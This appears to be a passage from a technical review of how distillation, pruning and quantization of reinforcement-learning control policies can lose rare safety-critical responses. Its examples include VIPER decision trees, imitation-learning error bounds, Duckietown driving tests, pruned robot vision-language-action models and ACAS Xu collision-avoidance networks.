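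1. Run the teacher a few times and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training set from the record, choosing each entry with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), the cost of the worst possible action in that state.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
4. Run the tree, and label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. Add these to the record.
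5. Go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

If an early tree lets the car drift onto the hard shoulder, the teacher labels those states with the steering that would bring the car back, and the next tree can learn from those examples.

Step 2 uses weighting because a student can copy most of the teacher's decisions correctly and still do badly. Bastani and colleagues show this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. The full prize is behind a side exit near the left-hand end, so the teacher walks left and takes the exit. The right-hand end gives nearly the full prize. With a full prize of 300 and a corridor of matching length, a student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 states it passes through but walks past the exit and gets nothing, whereas a student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher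 in 99 of its 100 states and can get 299.5. Neither student visits any state more than once, so visit counts couldn't have singled out the exit.

VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 runs each on Atari Pong, using seven measurements in place of the screen image. It produced a 769-node tree that achieved the perfect score of 21. DAgger, which doesn't use the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Since both methods let the student act, the weights probably explain the difference.

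VIPER also produced the toy Pong tree that could lose despite its perfect score. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss. The original network did not fail in that case, so simplification had lost a correct response to an unusual situation, despite the weighting and without affecting the measured score. Bastani and colleagues fixed the problem in two ways, by lengthening the paddle or by adding one test at the top of the tree that triggers a safer action in such cases. With either fix, they could prove that the tree never loses. For the pole-balancing task, they used a simplified model of the motion to prove that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up for the first ten steps.

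Visit counts also still matter, because a state that occurs n times in the record has a total weight of n × w(s), and a state that never occurs has none. Over 800 runs, a pedestrian who appears on one trip in 100,000 has less than a 1% chance of being recorded. Even if the pedestrian is recorded, the weighting might not favour that state. With the invented values for the motorway, w(s) is 100 on the empty road and 98 for either pedestrian, because the worst action is about equally bad in every state.

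### The default action decides what counts

A ranking of decisions by the effect of replacing them depends on what replaces them. If the default is to hold speed, braking for a pedestrian is among the most important decisions a car makes. If the default is to slow to a stop, the decision to brake adds little, and the important decision may be to keep moving when a lorry is close behind. If the default is to repeat the previous action, a car that has started braking will go on braking, so the first moment of braking gets nearly all the importance.

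When Pouget and colleagues switched the default from a repeated action to a random one, results generally got worse, though in many tasks they changed little or improved. The CartPole policy needed its original decisions in 41% of states instead of 31%, and on 61% of steps instead of 22%, to regain 90% of its reward. Policies for three Atari games that had regained 90% with the repeated action no longer did. In the Atari game Phoenix, however, the policy needed its original decisions on 26 percentage points fewer steps. A ranking is therefore a reliable guide to simplification only if the simplified policy will use the same default.

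### Decisions that back each other up

Suppose a car starts braking 100 metres from a pedestrian, and would still stop in time if it started at 60 metres. Removing either braking decision alone does no harm, but removing both is fatal. Any measure that changes only one decision at a time scores both at zero. Action-value gaps can have this problem because they assume that the original policy resumes after the mistake. The ranking in *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021), which compares the expected return from the original action with that from a random action at a single moment, can have it too. In tests on 20 small mazes with lava, the ranking performed about as well as fault localization. The paper leaves interactions between decisions to future work.

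Fault localization does better in principle, because each mutant run changes many decisions. With a mutation rate of 20%, which Pouget and colleagues use for MiniGrid and Atari, a run that takes the default action at 100 metres has a one in five chance of also taking it at 60 metres. If nothing else can cause a failure, the Ochiai score for either decision is √0.2, or about 0.45, compared with 1 for a decision with no backup. With three decisions that can each save the pedestrian, the score falls to 0.2. Each decision looks less important as the number of backups grows, so a method that prunes the lowest-ranked decisions first may remove them all.

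Levin and Chockler respond by ranking groups of states. They generate runs in which the policy takes the default action in most states, and record the few states where it kept its original action in the successful runs. They also generate runs in which the policy keeps its original action in most states, and record the states where it took the default in the failed runs. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, is then used to find states that tend to appear together in these lists, and each group is ranked by the reward the policy receives when it keeps its original actions only in that group.

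The results vary by game. In Krull, one version of the method beat both fault localization and the frequency ranking when measured by steps. In Bowling, by the same measure, one version reached 80% of the reward before the frequency ranking did, but the frequency ranking reached 95% first. The paper recommends trying several methods. It also suggests that no single state can be especially important in a complex environment. That may be true of an Atari score, where there is usually time to recover, but the side exit in the corridor and the last moment at which a car can still brake are counterexamples.

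### Reward, safety and states that never came up

A decision can matter for reward without mattering for safety. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computed best-minus-worst gaps in a small version of Pac-Man and found that, in scenarios about eating, the important states had food right next to Pac-Man. The gap is large there because Pac-Man either eats or moves away. A safety ranking has to be based on an outcome that concerns safety. Pouget and colleagues note that anyone testing a car could count a run as failed if it ends in a crash, and use driving straight ahead as the default. The ranking would then show which decisions prevent crashes.

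Ranking states by importance would preserve responses only to dangers that occur in the test runs. Pouget and colleagues give the lowest score to any state that never came up, and their pruned policies take the default action there. In the Atari game Boxing, 75% of the states that the pruned policy visited had not come up during ranking, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance. Randomly substituting default actions during the test runs does push the policy into states it wouldn't normally reach, but it doesn't make pedestrians appear on the motorway. If a pedestrian appears on one trip in 100,000, an engineer would need about ten million trips to collect 100 visits, the number in the falling-pole example. Pouget and colleagues suggest using the original policy's decision in every state that never came up, but then the engineer has to keep the original policy.

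Importance can also be calculated from a model of the environment, without any test runs. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) calculate, for each action, the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after taking it. They rank each state by the largest difference in this probability between any two of its actions. The ranking doesn't use visit counts, so a state that no run has ever reached can rank first.

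The method also accounts for backups, because it recalculates the ranking as information about the policy's actions comes in. At first, braking at 100 metres ranks low, since braking at 60 metres would still save the pedestrian. If the policy turns out not to brake at 60 metres, the calculation takes that failure as fixed, and braking at 100 metres then determines whether the pedestrian is saved.

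In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid where slippery tiles surrounded lava. One policy had always started from the same place in training, and another from random places. Pranger and colleagues checked the first policy's action in 33 of the 196 states, which was enough to classify all 196. They found 51 from which the policy was not guaranteed to avoid the lava, including any that no policy could make safe. The second policy passed in every state where safety was possible. The ranking still depends on the model. Braking for pedestrians can rank highly only if the model contains pedestrians, and if the model allows hard turns, using the worst pair of actions will again make an empty motorway look critical.

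## The argument that rare safety behaviour is lost, premise by premise

The case for expecting frequency-based simplification to remove safety behaviour has four premises:

1. A simplified policy of limited size copies the original most faithfully in the states that the original visits most.
2. The original policy rarely visits the states that are critical for safety.
3. The simplified policy's fallback behaviour in those states is unsafe.
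4. Average performance does not reveal the loss.

The conclusion is that a simplified policy can lose its responses to rare dangers, pass its performance test, and then cause harm. Premises 1 and 2 concern whether the responses disappear, premise 3 whether the loss causes harm, and premise 4 whether anyone notices it. Each premise is true of some systems and false of others.

### Where a small policy makes its mistakes

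Premise 1 fails if the smaller policy has enough capacity to match the original in every recorded state, because weighting states by visits then makes no difference. Such capacity seems to be common. Rusu and colleagues' students scored about as well as teachers fifteen times their size, and Kresse and Lampert's policies needed only 2 or 3 bits per weight. But both studies measured success by average score, which is a poor guide to behaviour in rare states if premise 4 is right.

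Spare capacity also does not help with states missing from the recording. Two students could behave identically except when a pedestrian steps onto the motorway, in which case one brakes and the other holds its speed. Both would fit a recording without pedestrians equally well, and nothing in the training would favour the one that brakes.

A better objection to premise 1 is that policies seldom keep a separate response for each danger. If a car's policy is to brake for any obstacle ahead, a student that keeps this rule for queues of traffic also keeps it for the pedestrian.

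This works when the rare response follows a common rule, but some dangers require an exception to one. A car behind slow traffic normally closes up and stops behind the vehicle in front. At a level crossing, it has to wait before the tracks until there is room on the far side, so a student that has learned only the common rule will stop on the tracks.

### Dangers that are rare because the policy avoids them

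Premise 2 is false for many dangers. A robot arm working beside people may have someone within reach every few minutes, and a car on a busy motorway has to keep its distance on every trip. Frequency-based simplification preserves responses to such frequent dangers, so the argument applies only to dangers that the original policy rarely encounters.

Some dangerous states, such as the pedestrian on the motorway, are rare because of the environment. Others are rare because the policy is good at avoiding them. For example, a car that holds its lane well rarely ends up on the hard shoulder.

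This effect is large in Rawat's machine example. Under the best policy, the worn state takes up only 31% of discounted time because the owner replaces the machine at the first inspection that finds it worn. If a simplified policy drops that decision and keeps the machine by default, a worn machine stays worn. The worn state's share then rises to about 82%, and the expected return falls from 5.34 to 3.45.

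Training can reduce visits much further. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) tracked a policy as it learned a problem with only two states. As the policy became more likely to stay in one state, its long-run share of time in the other fell from 20% to as little as one part in ten million, even though training could not progress without visits to that other state.

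### How one mistake leads to others

Research on imitation learning has studied this gap between the states the original visits and those the copy visits. An imitation learner, or student, learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour, so ordinary distillation is a form of imitation learning. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the student's errors can compound, and that its bound on how much worse the student can perform than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

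Suppose that a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and that the student's action differs from the expert's with probability ε in the states the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, there would be about Tε of them per run. But a mistake can take the student to a state that the expert never visited. The student has no examples to follow there, and it may go on making mistakes until the run ends. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and spoil up to T steps, which gives

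extra cost ≤ T²ε

With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, a run would average 0.1 mistakes if mistakes had no effect on later steps. If the first mistake instead ruins the rest of the run, the average is about 48 bad steps, within the bound of 100. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and in the others roughly half the steps are bad on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the cost does grow this fast in some problems, but it also gives a more favourable bound. Let ε now be the student's error rate in the states the student visits, and let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If u is 5, the same numbers give a bound of 0.5 instead of 100. This is why the paper's dataset-aggregation method,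 DAgger, trains on the student's own runs.

The expert can't recover from a crash, so u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise found that letting the student consult the expert during training does not help in the worst case.

Later work showed that the quadratic growth depends partly on how engineers train the student. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed students trained with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | s), which is large when the student gave little probability to the action that the expert took. They assumed that some setting of the student's parameters reproduces the expert exactly and that the student uses the same parameters at every step. For an expert that never acts at random, the loss of average return is then at most about

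R × log|Π| / n

Here R is the gap between the best and worst possible total reward of a run, |Π| is the number of policies that the student could turn out to be, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of the run no longer appears, although longer runs often have a larger R. The improvement comes from comparing whole runs instead of single steps. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. (For experts that do act at random, quadratic growth can return.)

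The result is reassuring about long runs but much less so about rare hazards. If a crash reduces the reward by 10,000, R is at least 10,000. With 1,000 recorded runs and a million candidate policies, the bound is then about 138, ignoring constant factors. A guarantee of losing no more than 138 is useless for a system that earns 100 per run.

Simplification also tends to break the assumption that the student can reproduce the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied students that cannot, such as a weaker student distilled from a powerful teacher. Error can then grow with the length of the run again. Even if the runs of some small policy closely resemble the expert's, training that adds up a separate loss for each step can miss that policy and find one whose error may be larger by a factor proportional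 to the number of steps. The same limit applies to methods that let the student act during training. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that avoids this limit, but it needs too much computation to be practical.

Errors can grow faster when actions vary continuously, as steering angles and brake pressures do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the system under control is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this with the growth for discrete actions, which is at most quadratic. Recordings that cover the relevant states well prevent exponential growth, but a recording of a competent driver contains few examples of getting back onto the road.

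Visit counts from the original policy can therefore badly understate how often a worse policy will be in danger. But this also makes the loss easier to notice, because a copy that keeps drifting onto the hard shoulder will do the same in a closed-loop test, where the copy does the driving. The argument is stronger for dangers that stay rare however the car drives, like the pedestrian on the motorway.

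### Safe for a car, fatal for an aircraft

The fallback may be safe, but frequency-based simplification doesn't check whether it is. For a car, slowing to a stop is often a good fallback, since a stationary car can do little damage and its passengers can usually wait for help. An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, so it would crash if the fallback cut its speed to zero. Holding course is usually safe for a while for an aeroplane in cruise, but not for a car approaching a pedestrian.

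A good objection to premise 3 is that an engineer who knows the vehicle can choose a suitable fallback, such as making a car stop. But stopping is dangerous on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel, and many student networks and decision trees have no designed fallback.

The random fallback of Mazoure and colleagues performs badly in almost every state that matters. If a car has four actions and must brake on ten consecutive steps to avoid a collision, random choice will brake on all ten about once in a million encounters.

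### What an average can hide

The performance difference lemma makes premise 4 precise. Kakade and Langford proved it in 2002, and the formula that Bastani and colleagues use for runs of fixed length expresses the same idea. For an original policy π and a simplified policy π′,

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d′(s) × [Q(s, π′(s)) − V(s)]

J stands for a policy's average return, the sum runs over all states, and Q and V are the original policy's values, as before. The bracket, called the advantage, is the change in the original policy's expected return if it takes the simplified policy's action once in state s and then goes back to its own. If the original policy always takes the same action in a given state, the advantage is zero wherever the two policies agree, and it is negative wherever the simplified policy's action is worse. The share of discounted time that the simplified policy spends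 in s is d′(s), and dividing by 1 − γ turns this share into a discounted number of visits. (If the simplified policy chooses at random, one averages the bracket over its choices.)

The lemma follows from considering a run that the simplified policy starts and the original policy takes over after some number of steps. If the original takes over immediately, the expected return is J(π). Each step of delay changes the expected return by the discounted advantage at that step. If the original never takes over, the expected return is J(π′), so the discounted advantages add up to J(π′) − J(π). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* proves the lemma by writing the return as a sum in which the intermediate values cancel.

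The machine example can be used to check this, because the two policies disagree only when the machine is worn. Keeping a worn machine for one more inspection and then following the best policy has an expected return of about 4.08, compared with 4.31 for replacing it at once, so the advantage of keeping it is about −0.23. The simplified policy spends 82% of its discounted time in that state, and 0.82 × (−0.23) × 10 gives the fall of 1.89 in the return. Using the original policy's 31% would have predicted a fall of only 0.72.

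A rare hazard is the reverse of that example, with few visits and a very large advantage. Suppose each run earns a reward of 100 and a hazard occurs once in 10,000 runs. The original policy brakes and loses no reward. The simplified policy no longer brakes, so it crashes and loses 10,000. This lowers its average return by 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, from 100 to 99, so it would pass a test that accepts any policy with at least 90% of the original's performance.

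Most tests would not reveal even the drop to an average of 99. A test of 1,000 runs meets no hazard about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. The simplified policy then scores exactly 100, and no statistic from the test, not even the worst run, distinguishes it from the original. About 9% of the time the test includes one crash, which lowers the average to 90, and the policy still just passes. It fails only with two or more crashes, which happens in about 0.5% of tests. An engineer who looked at the worst run instead of the average would catch the problem about 20 times as often, but would still usually miss it.

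The table shows how the true average return depends on the cost of a crash and on the fallback.

| Simplified policy | Crash costs 1,000 | Crash costs 10,000 | Crash costs 100,000 | Crash costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes at every hazard | 99.9 | 99 | 90 | 0 |
| Crashes at one hazard in ten | 99.99 | 99.9 | 99 | 90 |
| Brakes at every hazard, but abandons one run in 100 and earns nothing on it | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

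A policy that crashes at every hazard has a true average below 90 only if the crash penalty exceeds 100,000, the total reward from a thousand runs. Even with a penalty of 1,000,000, which lowers the true average to zero, a test of 1,000 runs would show a perfect score about 90% of the time. The overcautious policy in the bottom row never hurts anyone, but at a crash penalty of 10,000 it has the same average as the policy that crashes every time.

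Kakade and Langford had noticed the same weakness in training and called the average return "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states". They proposed starting runs from a wider spread of states. Testers can similarly start runs at the hazard, if they know what it is and how often it really occurs.

Guarantees about average return don't solve the problem, since even a guarantee that the average falls by no more than 1 would permit the policy that crashes at every hazard. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, distil a policy and a simplified model of its environment, and bound how far the model can differ from the real environment. They measure the model's errors over the states that a given policy visits because, they note, measuring them over all states is often infeasible. Their method also covers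 the probability of reaching a failure state, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but the error in that probability would have to be well below one in 10,000 to reveal this hazard.

### When dropping the response is reasonable

Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer the simplified policy. Every policy ignores some dangers. No car has a special response to an aeroplane landing on the road ahead, and engineers do more good by spending their effort elsewhere. Suppose the smaller policy reacts faster and so scores 102 on an ordinary run instead of 100, which gives it an average of 101 once crashes are included. If 10,000 is the right penalty for a crash, keeping the original policy means scoring 1 less per run on average to preserve one response. If the extra 2 comes from preventing minor collisions that injure people, keeping the braking response might even do more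 harm than good.

This reasoning is sound if the penalty for a crash reflects the actual harm. In the example, dropping the response is worthwhile as long as that penalty is below 20,000. If the correct penalty is 1,000,000, the simplified policy's true average is about 2, and dropping the response is a disastrous choice. Designers often choose rewards to make training work, and they can easily set the wrong penalty for an event that hardly ever happens in training. Distillation that only counts mismatches gives no extra weight to those that cause a crash.

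A large fleet makes the reasoning less comfortable but does not refute it, because the benefits multiply along with the crashes. At a million runs a day, the simplified policy would crash about 100 times a day and still earn more in total than the original. More importantly, the crashes may no longer be independent. Every vehicle has lost the same response, so many could crash on one foggy morning when people are stranded on several motorways. If the authorities then ground the whole fleet, the total loss from 50 crashes in a day could be far more than 50 times the loss from one.

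Irreversible harm is even harder to capture in an average. Suppose the first crash closes the operation permanently. With one hazard in 10,000 runs, an operation that uses the simplified policy can expect to last about 10,000 runs and earn about 1 million before paying for the crash. Over a planned life of 100,000 runs, the original earns 10 million. The averages of 99 and 100 look close because they are calculated as if each run starts afresh, which is true in a simulator but not for a company that a crash can close.

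A defender of the simplified policy can reply that the cost of such a crash should include the lost earnings, about 9 million. The average return would then be around −800, and nobody would choose the simplified policy if they knew the true average. This is correct, but it requires the designer to know in advance what a crash would end. If a crash kills someone, many people would also say that no number of successful runs could make up for it.

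## What experiments on compressed control policies show

Experiments on compressed policies go back at least to Rusu and colleagues, who trained small "student" networks to imitate larger "teacher" networks on Atari games. A student with a fifteenth of its teacher's parameters averaged 101.7% of the teacher's score over ten games, but its results varied widely, with 163.5% on Seaquest and 49.4% on Space Invaders. Even the student with a quarter of the parameters, which averaged 108.3%, reached only 78.6% on Space Invaders. The small students evidently played that game worse than their teacher, but the scores don't show which decisions were responsible.

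The test runs began from positions reached by professional human players rather than by the teacher, so a student that had only memorized the teacher's usual sequences would have struggled. But these positions came from ordinary games and were not selected for the risk of a disastrous move.

### Five driving tasks

Irfan and colleagues tested whether particular driving abilities remain after compression. They used Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of small cars in a model town, and set five tasks. In the first, the car follows its lane around a small loop, and in the second, around a larger one. The third adds pedestrians crossing the larger loop. The fourth replaces the pedestrians with a stop sign, where the car must stop, wait and drive on. The fifth includes both the pedestrians and the stop sign.

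They ran the original network and nine compressed versions eight times on each driving task, using the same eight random seeds for every version, for a total of 400 runs. Before seeing any results, they fixed a list of checks covering collisions, distance from pedestrians, leaving the lane, stopping at the line and starting again afterwards. The checks also limited how much worse a version could do than the original on the same seeds. A version passed a task only if it passed every check.

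| Version | Three tasks without a stop sign | Two tasks with a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | Fail | Fail |
| Pruned, then rounded to 8 bits | Fail | Fail |
| Pruned, then distilled on the combined task only | Fail | Pass |
| The same, then 8 bits with retraining on that task | Fail | No failure recorded |
| Pruned, then distilled on all five tasks | Pass | Pass |
| The same, then rounded to 8 bits | Pass | Fail: stops and never restarts |
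| The same, then 8 bits with retraining | Pass | Fail: drives through the line |
| The same, then rounded to 16 bits | Pass | Pass |
| Not pruned, rounded to 8 bits | Pass | Pass |

Pruning the network to less than a tenth of its size impaired driving on all four tasks. The pruned car completed three of eight runs on each of the two simple loops and none of the runs with pedestrians, and it violated the stop requirement in every run of the fourth task. This kind of pruning does not take states into account, so it did not protect even the most common behaviour.

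Distillation then restored the pruned network's performance, but only in situations covered by the training states. Irfan and colleagues trained two students with the same teacher, loss and training length. The student trained on states from the combined task completed every run of both stop-sign tasks and none of the other three. The student trained on 62,176 states spread across all five tasks passed all of them.

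The first student lacked ordinary lane following, the most common driving behaviour. This is surprising, because the combined task takes place on the same large loop as two of the tasks the student failed. Irfan and colleagues don't explain it. One possible explanation involves the network's 29 inputs, which include the distance to the stop line and whether the car still has to stop there. A road with no stop sign looks easier to a person, but it may give the student combinations of these inputs that never appeared in its training.

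This supports the claim that a student may do anything in states missing from its recording, which is one part of the argument about rare dangers. It doesn't test frequency weighting, because Irfan and colleagues sampled the training states to keep ordinary driving from dominating, and pedestrians and stop signs appear regularly in the tasks that include them. A direct test would train one student on states in their natural proportions and another on a balanced set, then compare the two in a rare hazard.

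State frequency doesn't explain the failures at 8 bits either, because stopping is a routine part of both stop-sign tasks and the network had passed both immediately before the rounding. After simple rounding, the car halted correctly about 20 centimetres before the line, but the network then kept commanding zero speed until time ran out. The car completed three of eight runs in the fourth task. When Irfan and colleagues retrained the network with the rounding in place, the car crossed the line illegally in four of eight runs in the fourth task and seven of eight in the combined task.

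Their tentative explanation is that a stop line requires sharp changes of behaviour. Near the line, a small change in the inputs has to switch the car between driving and waiting, so a small error can cause the wrong behaviour. Lane following tolerates small errors because the car can keep correcting them. Capacity seems to matter too. Eight bits were enough for the unpruned network, and apparently for the pruned one when it had trained only on the combined task.

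Similarity to the original network's actions poorly predicted how well a compressed version drove. By that measure, the version that drove through stop lines scored better than the one that froze in front of them, and the unpruned 8-bit network would have failed even though it passed every driving task. The measure was still somewhat informative, since the correlation between the turning commands of the version that froze and those of the original fell below the acceptance threshold on the two tasks that version failed.

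Irfan and colleagues conclude that engineers should run driving tests on a policy after every stage of compression. Such tests would catch failures as common as these, but a policy could complete eight runs without failing and still fail far too often for a real road.

### Training without the failures

If the training states determine what a student recovers, it matters which runs an engineer discards. In *COMPASS*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested leaving out failed runs. They trained four specialist navigation policies, for a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and two humanoids, and distilled them into a single policy that controls all four. This merges policies rather than shrinking one, but the training works the same way. The standard recording held about 40,000 frames per robot and could include runs in which the specialist crashed or ran out of time. For comparison, they trained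 a second student on successful runs only.

The researchers expected the cleaner data to help, but they report only a marginal improvement. Over the 16 combinations of robot and test environment, the success rate rose in seven and fell in nine, and the average change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The largest gain, four percentage points for one humanoid, may be a copying error, because both figures reported for that case are identical to those for another environment. With 640 trials per combination, chance could easily produce most of the other differences.

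Liu and colleagues suspect that removing the failures also removed corner cases the student could have learned from. This is plausible, since a run that ends in a crash often passes through difficult states first, and the specialist may have acted well in some of them. But the run also contains the mistake that caused the crash, which a student shouldn't copy. The two effects could cancel out in the average even if the student became worse at tight corners and better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues didn't test the students separately in such cases, so their explanation remains a guess.

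### Robot models with billions of parameters

The driving network in Duckietown was tiny, and Irfan and colleagues caution that larger policies may respond differently. Some recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and often have billions of parameters. In *Don't Run with Scissors*, Jabbour, Kim and colleagues (2025) pruned several of these models by setting two of every four weights to zero, a pattern that some graphics chips can use to run faster.

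Language models usually lose little accuracy when pruned. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 70-billion-parameter model that lost between 3% and 7% of its accuracy. But pruning OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm, reduced its success rate from 85.2% to zero. The share of its runs with a safety violation, such as a collision or a joint pushed past its limit, rose from 33.4% to about 50%. The success rate of NaVILA, which guides walking robots through buildings, fell from 43% to zero, and its unsafe runs rose from 23% to either 46% or 100%, depending on how the researchers chose the weights to remove. A third model controlled a real humanoid robot that had to put an apple in a bin. It succeeded in nine of ten trials before pruning and in none afterward. Nine of the ten trials after pruning were unsafe, with the robot often hitting the table or its own body.

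Jabbour and colleagues trace the difference to the structure of the weights. In the language models they examined, a few directions in each weight matrix carry most of the signal, so removing small weights does little damage. In OpenVLA the signal is spread more evenly. They therefore subtract the pruned weights from the originals, find the strongest components of the difference, and add those back while the robot runs:

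output = W_pruned x + A(Bᵀx)

Here x is a layer's input, and A and B are two narrow matrices that hold the restored components. The correction needs no training or recorded states, so it can't favour the situations in a recorded sample. With it, NaVILA regained its full success rate, and its rate of unsafe runs fell slightly below the original's. The arm models recovered less, with their average success rate rising from 3.6% to 40.4%, but their excess of unsafe runs shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 1.5. The humanoid succeeded in six of ten trials and was safe again.

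Success and safety can therefore recover to different degrees, or even move in opposite directions. When Jabbour and colleagues pruned only NaVILA's language layers, it succeeded in 23% of runs, and its unsafe rate was 2 points above the original's. When they pruned fewer of those layers, success rose to 25%, but the unsafe rate was 12 points above the original's, so choosing between the two versions by success would have favored the more dangerous one.

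None of these pruned models lost its safety behaviour unnoticed, because a robot that never completes its task will fail any reasonable test. Such a loss is harder to detect in a model that has been retrained to recover its success rate. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026), removing 63% of the parameters in a robot model's language network cut its success rate from 93.2% to 0.8%. Training on stored examples of the original model's internal activity closed most of the gap. A high success rate after such training doesn't show whether the model also recovered responses missing from the stored examples.

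Test results from before retraining are a poor guide to how well a compressed model will do afterward. *AutoPruner* (2026) compares two ways of deleting eight layers from the same kind of model. Before retraining, one version succeeded in 85.8% of runs and the other in 13.8%, but after equal retraining the second did better.

### Compressing a policy made for rare danger

Aircraft collision avoidance policies exist to prevent a rare event. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). The ACAS X family of systems watches for impending collisions and advises how to avoid them. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for alerts and changes of advice. They calculate the value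 of every advisory in every state and store the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current state in the table and gives the advisory with the best value.

For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, the table covers 120 million states and five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers would need one below about 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen replaced it with a 2.4-megabyte neural network that gave the same advisory in about 98% of states.

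Each pass through the training data included every state in the table once, regardless of how often aircraft visit it, so a state seconds from collision counted as much as one with a distant aircraft. Engineers had already reduced the table from one 180 times larger by removing states in regions where the values change smoothly. This kept the detail where it was most needed, even in regions aircraft rarely enter.

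Ordinary squared error was a bad training loss because the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal values in many states, so a small error can swap them. A network trained this way kept the table's turning advisories in only 72% to 74% of the states where the table advised a turn. Rusu and colleagues had found the same problem in the Atari game Breakout, where a student network trained on squared error reached 34% of its teacher's score, compared with 95% for one trained on probabilities.

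Julian and colleagues therefore made the loss asymmetric. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version of the formula. If e is the network's estimate minus the table's value, the loss with five advisories is

- e², if the error favours the table's choice
- 40(e² + |e|), if the network overrates one of the other advisories
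- 160(e² + |e|), if it underrates the best one

An error of 0.1 thus gives a loss of 0.01, 4.4 or 17.6, depending on its direction. With the original asymmetric loss, the share of turning advisories preserved rose to between 90% and 94%. The extra penalty doesn't depend on how dangerous the wrong advisory would be. But a very dangerous advisory normally has a much worse value in the table, so the network has to make a large error before it scores that advisory best, and the squared term penalizes large errors heavily.

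The single large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues split it into 45 small ones. They tested the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise and counted near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within a few hundred feet of each other.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversed advisory |
|---|---|---|
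| Table | 1,472 | 2.70% |
| Small networks, first attempt | 1,846 | 4.75% |
| With one penalty applied separately | 1,564 | 4.35% |
| Also trained with the adjustments made in flight | 1,451 | 3.14% |

The first attempt raised near-collisions by 25%. One cause was a safety rule in the table that heavily penalizes "clear of conflict" when the system has already advised a turn and the two aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a region, and the network reproduced this jump badly because it is a continuous function. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and calculated it separately in flight, which eliminated most of the increase.

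The other cause was a side effect of the asymmetric loss, which had widened the gap between the best advisory and the rest. As a result, the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the values in flight no longer changed the network's choice when they should have. Julian and colleagues corrected this by training the network on the choices the table makes after those adjustments. The final networks had 21 fewer near-collisions than the table, a difference small enough to be chance.

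Compression had therefore weakened a safety response for reasons unrelated to how often states are visited. The tests revealed this because every run was an encounter between aircraft. Katz and colleagues explain that testers draw encounters from statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, often built from radar tracks. The increase would have been much harder to see in simulations of ordinary flights.

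### What verification found

Even 10 million encounters cover only some of the ways in which two aircraft can meet. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to find starting positions that lead to them. They studied 45 networks that compress an early version of ACAS Xu and assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. They usually found such a starting position in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

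Random simulation under the same assumptions was much less effective. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. With altitudes converging, there were about seven in all 150 million runs. The random runs also missed whole kinds of failure. At equal altitude, they produced near-collisions only when the system's own aircraft flew at 452 feet per second or less, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

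These failures don't show that compression was to blame, because Bak and Tran didn't run the same encounters with the original table. In one case, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time, and the original table might well do no better. In another, the advice flips from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°. Both angles describe the same direction, so the network may have learned different advice for the same situation. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause.

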